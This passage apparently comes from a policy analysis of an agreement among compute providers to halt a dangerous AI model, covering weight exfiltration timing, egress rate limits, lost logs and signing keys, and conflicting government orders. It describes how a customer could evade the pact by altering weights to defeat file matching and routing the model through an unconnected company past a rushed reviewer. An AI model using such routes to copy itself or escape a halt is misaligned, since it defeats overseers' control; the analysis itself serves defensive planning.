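The terms would still have let a dangerous model run on borrowed machines for 31 minutes, long enough to send a trillion-weight model elsewhere 23 times over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection. The receiving provider could limit how fast a newly transferred AI workload can send out data during its first day. At 500 megabits per second, sending one copy would take almost four and a half hours, while ordinary text answers would hardly be affected. The limit wouldn't help if the customer already had a copy with a provider outside the pact.

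The fire might also have destroyed the logs, in which case people might not learn of the danger until the model attacked again, this time from the receiving provider's machines. It could also have destroyed the only key the first provider could use to sign a halt notice, so members should keep signing keys in more than one place and name deputies who can use them.

A determined customer could also change a few of the model's weights so that the file codes no longer matched, then submit the model through a company with no visible connection to the first. An unregistered AI workload of that size would go to a human reviewer, who could easily approve it in the rush of a large outage.

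Conflicting orders from two governments would be even harder to handle. An American authority might order a provider to halt the model while a European one ordered it to keep the model running for a ministry in Berlin. An American company with a data centre in Frankfurt could be subject to both orders, and no private contract could release it from either.
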